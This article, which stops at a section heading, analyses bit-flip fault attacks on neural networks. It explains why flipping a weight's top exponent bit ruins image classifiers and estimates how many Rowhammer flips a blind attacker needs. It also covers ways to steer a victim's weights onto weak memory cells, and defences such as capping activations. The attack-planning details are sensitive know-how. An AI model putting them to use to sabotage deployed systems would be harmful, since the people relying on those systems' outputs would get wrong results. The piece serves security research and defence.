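# Can blind hardware faults damage neural networks as badly as precise ones?

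## What can a blind attacker control, and what can a precise one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. To run a trained network, a computer loads these numbers into memory and reads them for every input. They never change in normal operation, but a hardware fault can change them. The smallest such change is a bit flip, in which one stored bit turns from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Some flips are accidental, while others come from a fault attack, a deliberate attempt to make hardware store or compute a wrong value.

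The image classifier VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, or about 4.4 billion bits at 32 bits each. A precise attacker, which some papers call "surgical", can choose one of those bits and flip it. A blind attacker can cause flips but can't choose which bits are flipped. Researchers have known since 2019 that the right single flip can ruin a network of this kind. The damage that a blind attacker or an accidental fault can do is harder to establish, and it depends first on how the computer represents each weight in bits.

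### The bits of a weight

The older research models mostly use 32-bit floating point (FP32), which is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent and 23 give the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent field read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and m is the mantissa. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, take 0.15625 as their example, which is 1.25 × 2^−3. A flip of the middle bit of the mantissa moves it only to about 0.15628. A flip of the top exponent bit raises e from 124 to 252, and the weight becomes 1.25 × 2^125, a number with 38 digits.

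The top exponent bit is so dangerous because it is nearly always 0 in trained weights, which mostly lie between −1 and 1. The bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Setting it to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^128. A weight between 1 and 2 instead becomes infinity or "not a number". The three exponent bits below it are 1 for any magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2, so flipping one of them can only shrink the weight.

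In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) work out how much each kind of bit flip can change a value. A mantissa flip changes it by at most half its size, and a sign flip by exactly twice its size. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 moves the value towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the value itself. Only an exponent flip from 0 to 1 has no useful limit. This fits the results of Hong and colleagues, who counted damaging flips by direction in five small models and found that all of them went from 0 to 1.

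Newer models use shorter formats. FP16, the standard 16-bit floating-point format, has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. BF16, another 16-bit format, keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32 and cuts the mantissa to seven. Eight-bit integers (INT8) have no exponent. Each weight is stored as one of 256 whole numbers, and a scale factor shared by many weights converts it back into a real value.

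| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Top exponent bit's share of the bits | 0.15625 after a flip of the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 1 in 32 | about 5.3 × 10^37 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 1 in 16 | 10,240 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1 in 16 | about 5.3 × 10^37 |
| INT8 | no exponent | none | about −0.84 (top integer bit, scale 1/128) |

BF16 is the worst format for the defender. It has the same huge range as FP32 in half the bits, so a random bit flip in a weight is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit as it is in FP32. Large language models use little of that range. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that their BF16 weights take only about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values, and *LCT* (2026) reports that nine to eleven values cover at least 99% of the weights in each of the largest parameter groups of one 8-billion-parameter model. Because the weights'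 magnitudes are small and tightly clustered, the top exponent bit is 0 in almost all of them.

The INT8 row uses an arbitrary scale of 1/128, so the computer stores 0.15625 as the integer 20. Flipping the top bit of a signed 8-bit integer shifts it by 128, so 20 becomes −108 and the weight becomes about −0.84. That is badly wrong, but it is still a value that an ordinary weight in the same model could have. The scale factors are usually floating-point numbers, so this limit does not apply to them.

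### How Rowhammer flips bits

A computer's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit in a tiny capacitor that is either charged or empty. The capacitors are arranged in rows. To read a bit, the memory controller opens its row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it, copies the whole row into a buffer, and then closes the row. Capacitors leak, so the controller has to refresh every row periodically, at least once every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 chips.

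Rowhammer exploits the leak. If a program opens and closes the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, the voltage swings make some cells in the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh reads back as the wrong value. The program never writes to those rows and needs no special privileges, only a way to get past the processor's cache so that each read reaches the memory chip. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In the most susceptible case, 139,000 openings of a row were enough.

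Most cells never flip. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was susceptible. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), a summary of the same work, reports that over 70% of the cells that failed did so in all ten repeats of a test. Each chip therefore has its own weak cells in fairly stable locations, which an attacker can learn.

Each weak cell also flipped in only one direction. Hammering drained charge from the capacitors, so cells that store a 1 as a full capacitor could only flip from 1 to 0, and cells that store a 1 as an empty capacitor could only flip from 0 to 1.

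Work on the later DDR4 generation complicates this rule. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports that hammering the row on one side of the victim row produced 0-to-1 flips at some bit positions and 1-to-0 flips at the positions between them. Hammering the row on the other side swapped the two sets. The direction of the flips therefore still follows a fixed pattern, but one that depends on which neighbour the attacker hammers. Attackers often hammer both neighbours at once, which produces flips in both directions. The 0-to-1 flips start at fewer activations, but at the maximum hammering count 1-to-0 flips are clearly more numerous in every chip that *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) covers.

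The direction of a flip matters for neural networks because a weight becomes enormous when its top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1. That bit is almost always 0, so a memory cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 usually has no effect on it.

Rowhammer is the usual example in this literature because software alone can trigger it. An attacker can also disturb a chip's voltage and clock, as the CLKSCREW attack did on mobile processors, or aim a laser at the chip. Natural radiation also flips bits.

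### What counts as damage

Most studies of image classifiers measure harm by the relative accuracy drop, or RAD, which Hong and colleagues define as

RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the RAD is 0.1. If it falls from 80% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing on the ImageNet benchmark's thousand categories, the RAD is nearly 1. Random guessing on a task with ten categories is about 10% accurate, so a classifier reduced to guessing there has a RAD of roughly 0.9.

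Hong and colleagues call a bit damaging if flipping it alone causes a relative accuracy drop (RAD) above 0.1, and they call a parameter vulnerable if it contains at least one damaging bit. This threshold is low, so a count of damaging bits doesn't distinguish flips that make a network somewhat worse from flips that stop it working.

RAD also measures only indiscriminate damage, meaning a general loss of accuracy. An attacker who wants a particular photograph to receive a particular wrong label, with everything else left intact, needs RAD to stay low.

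### Location and knowledge

*Terminal Brain Damage* describes a cloud server where the victim runs a network in one virtual machine, the attacker rents another on the same physical computer, and the two share memory chips. Hong and colleagues classify these attackers by their control over the location of faults, which separates precise attackers from blind ones, and by their knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, at least in part, while a black-box attacker knows neither.

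An attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, because that is fixed at manufacture, but they can control where a fault lands by moving the victim's data onto a weak cell. The attacker first hammers their own memory and notes which cells flip and in which direction. Then they arrange for the victim's weights to occupy one of those cells. Hong and colleagues describe doing this through memory deduplication, which saves space by merging identical pages from different virtual machines into one physical copy. The attacker loads a page identical to one of the victim's, waits for the merge, and flips a bit in the shared copy. This route only works for someone who already has part of the model, so in practice location control and knowledge of the model are not fully independent.

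Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, found a route without that requirement on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. Their attacker holds a large block of memory and releases the piece containing the weak cell just before the victim requests memory. The memory manager in their set-up reuses freed memory at once, so the victim's weights land there. They found only eight flips across the four memory banks they hammered, six of them from 0 to 1. Of the four they tried on FP16 models, two hit the top exponent bit. Between attempts they shifted the victim's data by a random distance. This gave the attacker partial control, because a given weak cell always affected the same bit position but in a randomly selected weight.

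The blind attacker whom Hong and colleagues simulate is fairly well placed. The attacker's bit flips can hit weights or program code, but only within the memory of the victim's process. Hong and colleagues argue that even limited knowledge of how the system allocates memory is enough to confine the flips this way. An attacker without that knowledge would waste many flips on unrelated data and might crash the machine.

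A precise attacker gains a lot from knowing the model's weights. One who knows nothing about the model does best to flip the top exponent bit of any weight, which does damage 42.1% of the time in the VGG16 sample. An attacker who knows the weights can test candidate bits on a private copy, pick one that is certain to work, and choose between a mild loss of accuracy and a total one.

A blind attacker's chance of success per flip is the number of damaging bits divided by the total number of bits. Counting only top exponent bits, one in each 32-bit weight, Hong and colleagues put this chance at 42.1% / 32, or 1.32%. Having a full copy of the model and a list of every damaging bit would not change it, because the attacker still could not control where the next flip lands. The copy could help with planning, for instance in deciding which of several victims is the most fragile or how many flips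 to allow for.

The figure is an estimate. Hong and colleagues call it a lower bound because flips in other exponent bits sometimes do damage too. The estimate also treats every bit as equally likely to flip, which is not true of real chips because their cells flip in only one direction.

### Existence, odds and supply

Suppose each flip that reaches the model has the same chance p of hitting a damaging bit, independently of the others. Then the chance that k flips include at least one hit is

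1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula separates three questions that people often conflate when discussing bit flips: whether a catastrophic bit exists (p > 0), how likely a random flip is to hit one (the size of p), and whether the attacker can cause enough flips in the memory that holds the model (how large k can get).

Searching for the worst bit in a network shows only whether a damaging bit exists. If just one of VGG16's 4.4 billion bits were catastrophic, a precise attacker could exploit it, but a blind attacker would almost never hit it. The best-known result from Hong and colleagues is that 40–50% of a model's parameters are vulnerable. The chance that a random bit flip does damage is around thirty times lower than that, because each parameter has 32 bits and typically only about one of them is damaging when flipped.

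An attacker can improve poor odds by flipping more bits. At 1.32% per flip, eight flips scattered through the weights would succeed about 10% of the time, and 53 would succeed slightly more than half the time. The number of flips an attacker can get varies enormously with the hardware. Lin and colleagues got their eight from a campaign that took 30 hours per memory bank. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards, and cites up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte for an attack on ordinary DDR4 memory. Error-correcting memory, when enabled, removes many such flips before they do any harm. Without it, and if the attacker could hammer every row around the model, 550,000 flips per gigabyte would put about 300,000 flips into VGG16. The attack would then probably succeed even if only one bit in 100,000 were damaging.

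## How much damage can one well-chosen bit do?

Until 2019, researchers who studied memory errors in neural networks mostly corrupted weights at random and averaged the results. The averages were reassuring, and so was engineers' experience with pruning, in which they routinely delete most of a network's weights to save space and lose little accuracy. In *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the 2019 study *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong (2020) argues that such averages hide the worst case, which the study searched for one bit at a time.

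Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers trained on the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet. In the eight MNIST models, they flipped every bit of every parameter in turn and measured accuracy on the full validation set after each flip. This would have taken about 942 days for VGG16, so they used shortcuts for the larger models. They measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images, and flipped only the exponent bits in the CIFAR10 models and only the top exponent bit in the ImageNet models. For ImageNet, they also tested only 20,000 randomly chosen parameters per model and averaged the results over five such samples. Skipping bits can only leave damage undetected, so the counts for the larger models are probably slightly low.

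| Task | Models | Parameters per model | Vulnerable parameters | Largest RAD from one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 21,840 to 85,670 | 45–51%, and 99% in one model | 0.98–0.99 |
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 197,726 to 14.7 million | 41–47% | 0.93–0.99 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 25.6 million to 138 million | 41–49% | 0.99–1.00 |

Each of the 19 models had at least one bit that, when flipped, reduced its accuracy by more than 90%. On the ten-category tasks, some flips made the network less accurate than guessing. A RAD of 0.98 leaves the basic MNIST model about 2% accurate, whereas a network that gave the same answer to every image would be right about 10% of the time. The damaged model's output must therefore still depend on the image, but in a way that makes it almost always wrong.

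### What "half of the parameters" means

People usually repeat this study's finding that about half of a network's parameters are vulnerable, but far fewer than half of the bits are. In the basic MNIST model, Hong and colleagues found 10,972 vulnerable parameters out of 21,840, but only 11,019 damaging bits among the sign and exponent bits, or about 1.6% of the model's 698,880 bits.

The threshold for "vulnerable" is only 10%, so the term doesn't mean that the network collapses. Hong explains that the threshold is this low because earlier attempts to degrade networks, for example by slipping bad examples into the training data, had struggled to do more damage than that.

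The appendix of *Terminal Brain Damage* has counts at higher thresholds for 15 of the models. In LeNet5, one of the MNIST models, 47% of the parameters can cause a RAD above 0.1 and about 40% can cause one above 0.5. The share also falls as the threshold rises in the other MNIST models, the CIFAR10 models, and two of the ImageNet models, AlexNet and VGG16. But in ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3 it hardly changes even at a threshold of 0.8, so a flip of the top exponent bit that does any real damage to these networks usually destroys the classifier. The low threshold therefore exaggerates the danger only for some models.

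### From one weight to every prediction

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an activation function. In most of these networks the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Take the weight of 0.15625 again, with an input of 0.5. The product is about 0.08, one small term among many. If the top exponent bit flips, the weight becomes 1.25 × 2^125 and the product becomes about 2.7 × 10^37. FP32 keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding the neuron's other terms to this number doesn't change it. The sum is positive, so ReLU passes it on.

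Each neuron that receives this value in the next layer multiplies it by a weight. A weight of 0.02 gives about 5 × 10^35, and a weight of −0.03 gives about −8 × 10^35, which ReLU turns into zero. If the layer is fully connected, it then holds only enormous numbers and zeros, and the signs of the weights, rather than the picture, determine which neurons get which. This continues through the later layers until one category gets an enormous score, and it tends to be the same category for every image. If the numbers grow past about 3.4 × 10^38, the largest value FP32 can hold, they become infinite. Subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number" (NaN), which spreads through later calculations that use it.

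A corrupted weight has no effect when its input is zero, as the output of a ReLU often is. This is probably one reason an enormous weight doesn't always destroy a model's accuracy. In their conference slides, Hong and colleagues show a bit flip that turns a weight of 0.3504 in a small MNIST model into 1.2 × 10^38. Accuracy falls from 98.53% to 57.52%, which is still far better than guessing. A convolutional layer applies the same weight at every position in the image, so there are many more chances for the input to be non-zero.

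A weight can also ruin a network without reaching 10^37. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies an ordinary weight by only 65,536. Lin and colleagues used real Rowhammer flips to hit that bit in FP16 versions of the same five ImageNet architectures. In the worst of 50 attempts, accuracy fell to 0.12% or less in every network. The two flips that landed in the mantissa instead never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points. The experiment is good confirmation of the 2019 result because it used physical memory and a different number format, but it shows the worst outcome of 50 attempts, not the typical one.

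*The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports a similar effect from an electromagnetic pulse aimed at a chip. A single pulse pushed some FP32 weights beyond 10^30 and turned just over 1% of the weights in each affected block into NaN.

### Which flips do damage, and in which networks

Pruning helps explain why only 0-to-1 flips did damage in the 2019 tests. A 1-to-0 flip in the exponent shrinks a weight, which is roughly what engineers do on purpose when they prune it. Losing one weight does a network little harm, but a 0-to-1 flip in the exponent can make a weight extremely large, which networks tolerate far less well.

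Lower exponent bits can also do damage. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 at the bottom to 7 at the top, setting bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^(2^j). This factor dominates the expected error that *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives for floating-point weights. Even for bit 3, the factor is 256, which turns a weight of 0.005 into 1.28. That may be far larger than the neighbouring weights.

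*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) found this pattern in a 32-bit network that labels every pixel of a road scene. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 did the most damage, as in 2019, and that bit was 0 in over 99.9% of the parameters. But flipping exponent bit 3 also did noticeable damage in one layer, where that bit was 0 in 97% of the parameters.

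For activations too, the damage from a flip depends on the original value. *TreeFI* (2026) reports tests on a layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier, with 65,536 single flips at each of two bit positions. Flipping the same bit had little or no effect on accuracy for some original values and caused a steep drop for others.

#### The sign of the weight

In a hidden layer that follows a ReLU, none of the inputs is negative. If a positive weight becomes enormous, the neuron's sum becomes enormous and positive, and ReLU lets it through. If a negative weight becomes enormous, the sum becomes enormous and negative, and ReLU replaces it with zero, so the rest of the network behaves much as if that neuron had been pruned. About half of the weights in a typical trained network are negative, which accounts for most of the "half" figure.

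The first and last layers are exceptions. In LeNet5, Hong and colleagues found vulnerable negative weights there as well as positive ones. They suspect that corrupting a weight in the first layer acts much like corrupting the image. The last layer has no ReLU to remove a huge negative score, so the network stops predicting the category that received it. With ten equally common categories, that alone lowers accuracy by about a tenth, which is close to the threshold for damage.

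Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues saw the same thing in the biases of their network's final layer, which are constants that the neurons add to their sums. After the top exponent bit of a negative bias flipped, the network never predicted the corresponding class again, while the same flip in a positive bias made it predict that class everywhere.

Changing the activation function directly tests this explanation. PReLU multiplies negative sums by a learned factor instead of turning them into zero, and even a small fraction of 10^37 is enormous. When Hong and colleagues trained the basic MNIST model with PReLU in place of ReLU, keeping the rest of the architecture the same, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. The "half" figure is therefore specific to networks that use ReLU.

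#### Width, dropout and batch normalization

A bigger network isn't safer, at least by this measure, because extra neurons can't offset a single corrupted value that is larger than all the others put together. Doubling the width of every layer in the basic MNIST model increased the number of parameters about fourfold, but the vulnerable share only went from 50.2% to 50.0%. In a CIFAR10 model, it went from 46.7% to 46.8%.

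Dropout and batch normalization, two common training techniques, didn't help much either. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely on any small group of them. Batch normalization rescales the values that pass between layers. Hong and colleagues expected both to help because they tend to make weights smaller. The largest improvement came from dropout in a CIFAR10 model, where the vulnerable share fell from 46.8% to 40.5%, and several other cases barely changed. This makes sense because the multiplier is so large that even a weight ten times smaller than 0.15625 turns into a number with 37 digits.

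The parameters that batch normalization adds vary a lot in how sensitive they are to corruption. Corrupting the stored means and variances did negligible damage in the 2019 tests. But the scale factors were the most sensitive parameters in the road-scene network of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, because they are usually close to 1, and flipping the top exponent bit of such a number can turn it into infinity or NaN.

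The vulnerable share varied little across the five ImageNet architectures, with InceptionV3 lowest at 40.8%. That model includes extra classifiers used only during training, so a flip in them can't hurt the trained network. Excluding them raised the figure to 46.5%.

Flipping the same bit can also damage more than one model. Developers often build a new classifier by taking a public network, freezing its early layers and retraining the rest. Hong and colleagues did this with VGG16 for traffic signs and ResNet50 for flowers. All the vulnerable parameters they found in the frozen layers of the public network were also vulnerable in the new classifier, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. A precise attacker could therefore look for targets in the public network without seeing the private classifier built from it.

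#### Sign flips

Hong and colleagues argued in 2019 that flipping a weight's sign bit can't do severe damage, because typical weights lie between −1 and 1 and so change by at most 2. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found exceptions. The image classifier ShuffleNetV2 lost 93.9% of its accuracy after one chosen sign flip, and ResNet-50 lost 99.8% after two. Hong and colleagues could not have found such bits in their ImageNet models, because they flipped only top exponent bits there.

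These sign bits are rare, however. For many of the architectures that Galil and colleagues tested, even 100,000 random sign flips didn't consistently reduce accuracy. Their result makes a precise attacker more dangerous by adding a new kind of target, but it hardly changes how much damage a blind attacker can expect to do.

### Capping the activations

If the damage comes from enormous activations, capping them should prevent most of it. Hong and colleagues tested this with ReLU6, a version of ReLU that never outputs more than 6. Training the basic MNIST model from scratch with ReLU6 reduced the vulnerable share from 50.2% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy.

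Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so for AlexNet and VGG16 they replaced the activation function in the trained models instead. They tried ReLU6 and a version that caps each layer's activations at the largest value observed in that layer on validation images.

| Model | Activation function | Accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
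| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | fitted ceiling | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | fitted ceiling | 64.3% | 12.1% |

The large drop in vulnerable parameters is strong evidence for the mechanism. But ReLU6 is a poor defence for an already trained model, because it also cuts off ordinary activations, which often exceed 6 in these networks. Even without an attack, it lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 17 points and VGG16's by 26. The fitted ceiling works almost as well and doesn't reduce accuracy.

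Neither version removes the problem completely. Hong and colleagues point to the last layer, which has no ReLU to replace and so has no ceiling. This can't fully explain the result for VGG16, because about 12% of its parameters remain vulnerable and the last layer contains only about 3%. Most of the vulnerable parameters must be in earlier layers, where a neuron stuck at its ceiling presumably still sends a strong false signal.

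A ceiling also doesn't stop NaN, because NaN isn't larger or smaller than any number. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared ReLU with two functions whose output always lies between 0 and 1, the sigmoid and an approximation of it that takes less computation. The average error rate from a single flip fell from 4.2% with ReLU to 2.6% with the sigmoid and 2.3% with the approximation. In the two bounded networks, almost all the remaining errors from flips of the top exponent bit came from parameters between 1 and 2, which the flip had turned into NaN. The bounded networks were also slightly less accurate before any flips, and training them took 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200.

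Applying the limit to every activation for every input also adds computation. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) proposes bounding the weights instead, partly for this reason. A fitted limit may also add no protection to a network that already clips its activations. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that clipping left the attack's success rate unchanged in all six 8-bit classifiers it covers, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips activations at nearly the same limits and a corrupted bias can hold its channel at the limit for every input.

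## How often does a blind attacker hit a damaging bit?

Hong and colleagues estimate that a random bit flip in VGG16 has a 1.32% chance, or about one in 76, of hitting a damaging bit. This is a lower bound because it counts only top exponent bits, but it is probably close to the true figure. In their smaller models, they also tested the other exponent bits. Counting one damaging bit per vulnerable parameter misses only 47 of the 11,019 damaging bits in the basic MNIST model, and seven of nearly 1.2 million in the CIFAR10 version of AlexNet. The chance per flip is slightly higher in the basic MNIST model than in VGG16, mainly because a larger share of its parameters is vulnerable.

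### From one flip to many

With a chance p per flip, k independent flips include at least one hit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to a desired chance c and solving for k gives the number of flips the attacker needs:

k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is roughly 0.69/p for an even chance and 3/p for a 95% chance. With the counts from Hong and colleagues, the formula gives these figures:

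| Model | Chance of damage per flip | Flips for an even chance | Flips for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 1.32% | 53 | 226 |
| DenseNet161 (ImageNet) | 1.53% | 45 | 195 |
| AlexNet (CIFAR10) | 1.48% | 47 | 201 |
| Basic MNIST model | 1.58% | 44 | 189 |
| Basic MNIST model with PReLU | 3.11% | 22 | 95 |
| VGG16 with a fitted ceiling on activations | 0.38% | 183 | 787 |

The chance of hitting a damaging bit depends a lot on the activation function and very little on the architecture. With the fitted ceiling on activations, a blind attacker needs about 3.5 times as many flips to damage VGG16. This helps against an attacker who can cause a few dozen flips, but not against one who can cause thousands.

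The formula treats each flip as a separate attempt, so it ignores flips that do damage only in combination and slightly underestimates the attacker's chances. It also assumes that every bit is equally likely to flip, whether it holds a 0 or a 1, and that flips are independent, but none of these assumptions holds in real memory.

### Which weak cells count

The flip records that Hong and colleagues used come from *Defeating Software Mitigations Against Rowhammer*, in which Tatar, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018) tested 33 memory setups on ordinary desktop hardware. Each setup was a single DDR3 module or a matched set, and 14 produced flips. In each of those 14, they hammered 128 MiB of memory and recorded the location and direction of every flip. They filled the victim rows once with zeros and once with ones, so the records include flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.

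The balance between the two kinds varies enormously. These are six of the fourteen setups, hammered from both sides:

| Setup | All flips recorded | 0-to-1 flips | Share that are 0-to-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 21,542 | 21,538 | nearly 100% |
| E2 | 24,587 | 16,320 | 66% |
| G1 | 15,990 | 7,851 | 49% |
| F1 | 413,796 | 5,927 | 1.4% |
| I1 | 130,187 | 4,781 | 3.7% |
| C1 | 16,489 | 1,365 | 8.3% |

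The 0-to-1 flips are the ones that matter for a neural network. By that measure, A2 is more than three times as dangerous as F1, even though F1 has the most flips overall, 19 times as many as A2.

The formula accounts for this if k counts only the 0-to-1 cells underneath the model. Each of these cells has a 1.32% chance of lying under one of VGG16's damaging bits. Often the cell lies under a bit that is already 1, so it has no effect. On F1, so few of the weak cells flip from 0 to 1 that the chance of damage per weak cell is only about 0.02%.

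The flips aren't independent over time either. When Tatar and colleagues profiled the same memory ten times in a row, 80–90% of the flips showed up every time. An attacker who hammers the same rows again will therefore mostly get the same flips. To get another chance at hitting a damaging bit, they have to hammer other rows or wait until the system loads the model elsewhere in memory.

### The simulated blind attack

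Hong and colleagues first built their attack on a physical machine. After preliminary tests, they concluded that results from their few memory modules would be hard to generalize, so they switched to a simulation based on records of 12 of the memory setups.

Hong and colleagues simulated an attack on a program that continually classified ImageNet images with VGG16. In each run, the attacker made up to 300 hammering attempts without controlling where in the program's memory the flips landed, so the flips could corrupt the code as well as the weights. The researchers assumed that hammering a row takes 200 milliseconds, so a full run would take one minute. A run counted as a success if the model's RAD went above 0.1. Otherwise, it ended when the program crashed or the attacker ran out of attempts. The researchers did 25 runs for each of the 12 setups, or 300 runs in total.

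On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs succeeded (62%). The attack worked in 24 of 25 runs on A2 but only one on C1, where the other 24 runs used up all their attempts. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, compared with about 187 that damaged the model. Hong and colleagues attribute the low crash rate to the model taking up most of the program's memory, so few flips hit anything else that matters. A low crash rate also helps the attacker, because a program that keeps running and gives wrong answers attracts less attention than one that stops.

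A caption in the paper probably swaps the labels C1 and I1. It describes C1 as moderately vulnerable and I1 as the least vulnerable of the three setups shown, but C1 has the fewest 0-to-1 flips of all 12 setups, and I1 has 3.5 times as many. When flips in both directions are counted, I1 has nearly eight times as many as C1. In their conference slides, Hong and colleagues describe the chip with one success in 25 as the least vulnerable.

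### Comparing the simulation with the formula

We can use the flip records to check whether the simple formula predicts these results. A row holds 8 KiB, so the 128 MiB that Tatar and colleagues profiled contain 16,384 rows. A2 therefore has about 1.3 useful cells per row, and C1 has about one for every 12 rows. If each attempt hammers a new row full of weights, 300 attempts reach about 394 useful cells on A2 and 25 on C1.

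With those numbers and p = 1.32%, the formula gives a success rate of 99.5% on A2 and 28% on C1. The average over all 12 setups is 71%, or 17.7 successes in 25 runs. Hong and colleagues observed 15.6. The agreement is good for such a crude model. Some attempts must have hit code or other data instead of weights, which would explain at least part of the gap.

C1 is the exception. The formula predicts about seven successes there, and getting only one would be very unlikely if the prediction were right. The reason may be that few of C1's cells that flip from 0 to 1 are at the position of a top exponent bit. In the same paper, Hong and colleagues counted how many rows a precise attacker has to hammer before finding a cell that is. The median over the 12 setups was 64 rows, about what evenly scattered cells would give, but on C1 it was 4,679. If these cells on C1 were spread evenly over the 32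 bit positions of a weight, the attacker would have found one at the right position about every 384 rows.

The weak cells on C1 therefore seem to be clustered, or to fall mostly at other bit positions. If there is only one suitable cell per 4,679 rows, a run of 300 attempts reaches one about 6% of the time, and the weight stored there is vulnerable in 42% of those cases. The expected number of successes in 25 runs is then 0.7, much closer to the one that occurred.

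The formula works well as an average over many chips but can be off by a factor of ten for a particular one. The error can go in either direction, since the weak cells on another chip might happen to be concentrated in the top exponent position.

### How bad is a successful attack?

The 62% success rate is easy to misread as the chance of destroying the model, but a success only required a RAD above 0.1.

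Some runs were catastrophic. The only success on C1, the memory with the fewest useful flips, came from a single flip that caused one of the largest drops in the experiment. Its RAD was 0.9992, which leaves an accuracy of roughly 0.05%, lower than random guessing among a thousand categories. The number of weak cells affects how often an attack succeeds, but the damage from each flip depends on the weight it hits.

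Hong and colleagues plot the distribution of the drops and report a median RAD above 0.1. They conclude that a blind attacker can expect at least that much damage on average. This is weaker evidence than it appears because they computed the distribution over "effective" flips, which they define elsewhere in the paper as flips that cause a RAD above 0.1. If the word has the same meaning here, the median had to be above 0.1. The median doesn't measure the damage from a typical random flip, which is not noticeable.

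The separate counts at stricter thresholds are more informative. In ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, those counts hardly fall, so the chance that a random flip causes near-total collapse is almost the same as the chance that it causes any damage, about 1.3–1.5%. In LeNet5, one of the MNIST models, the chance falls from about 1.5% for a RAD above 0.1 to 1.25% for a RAD above 0.5.

VGG16, the only model in the blind simulation, is one of the networks where the share of vulnerable parameters falls at stricter thresholds. The chance of collapse in the simulation must therefore have been lower than 62%, but not necessarily by much, because most runs had several chances to hit a damaging bit. For example, if only half of VGG16's damaging bits could destroy it, the number of flips needed for a 50% chance of destroying it would double to about 105, but the predicted success rate over the 12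 setups would fall only from 71% to 51%.

### What the simulation takes for granted

Hong and colleagues ran the blind attack only on VGG16, to save time. In another network with a similar share of vulnerable parameters, a flip that hits the weights should be about as likely to do damage. But VGG16 is unusually large for an image classifier, at about 528 MiB in FP32. ResNet50 has less than a fifth as many parameters, so its weights would probably take up a smaller share of the program's memory, and more flips would miss them.

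The assumption that all the flips land inside the victim's program matters much more. If the attacker scattered flips at random over a machine with 16 GiB of memory, only about 3% of them would hit VGG16. The chance of damage per flip would fall to about 0.04%, and the attacker would need around 1,600 flips, instead of 53, for an even chance of damage. The other flips would hit the operating system and other programs, so the low crash rate in the simulation would no longer be a good guide. Hong and colleagues argue that attackers can avoid this by influencing memory allocation. They also say that the success of an attack on arbitrary system memory depends too much on the particular environment to study in general.

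The simulation also uses the records for double-sided hammering, where the attacker repeatedly opens the rows on both sides of the victim's row. To do this to someone else's weights, the attacker's own data must be on both sides of them. Tatar and colleagues also recorded the flips from one-sided hammering. On A2, the number of 0-to-1 flips falls from 21,538 to 159, and on four of the 12 setups that Hong and colleagues used, it falls to zero. Putting the one-sided numbers into the formula lowers the average success rate for a one-minute run from 71% to about 1%.

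This makes memory layout one of the most important unknowns in the experiment. The simulated attacker doesn't know which weights they are hitting, but they must know a good deal about how the computer arranges its memory. The flip records also depend on that knowledge. Tatar and colleagues worked out how the memory controller and the modules translate addresses into physical rows, and on one of the most vulnerable setups their tool found seven to nine flips per row. Earlier tools found at most slightly more than one per row on the same memory, and in one configuration they found none.

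The 12 setups are a selection from the 33 that Tatar and colleagues tested. Nineteen of the others produced no flips in an initial run. Two more produced flips but had at most one from 0 to 1, and Hong and colleagues left those out. If the attack would have failed on all 21, the average success rate across all 33 is about 23%. That is still high for an attacker who knows nothing about the model, although it applies to the DDR3 memory of the time and assumes that nothing corrects the errors.

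### Why earlier studies found networks resilient

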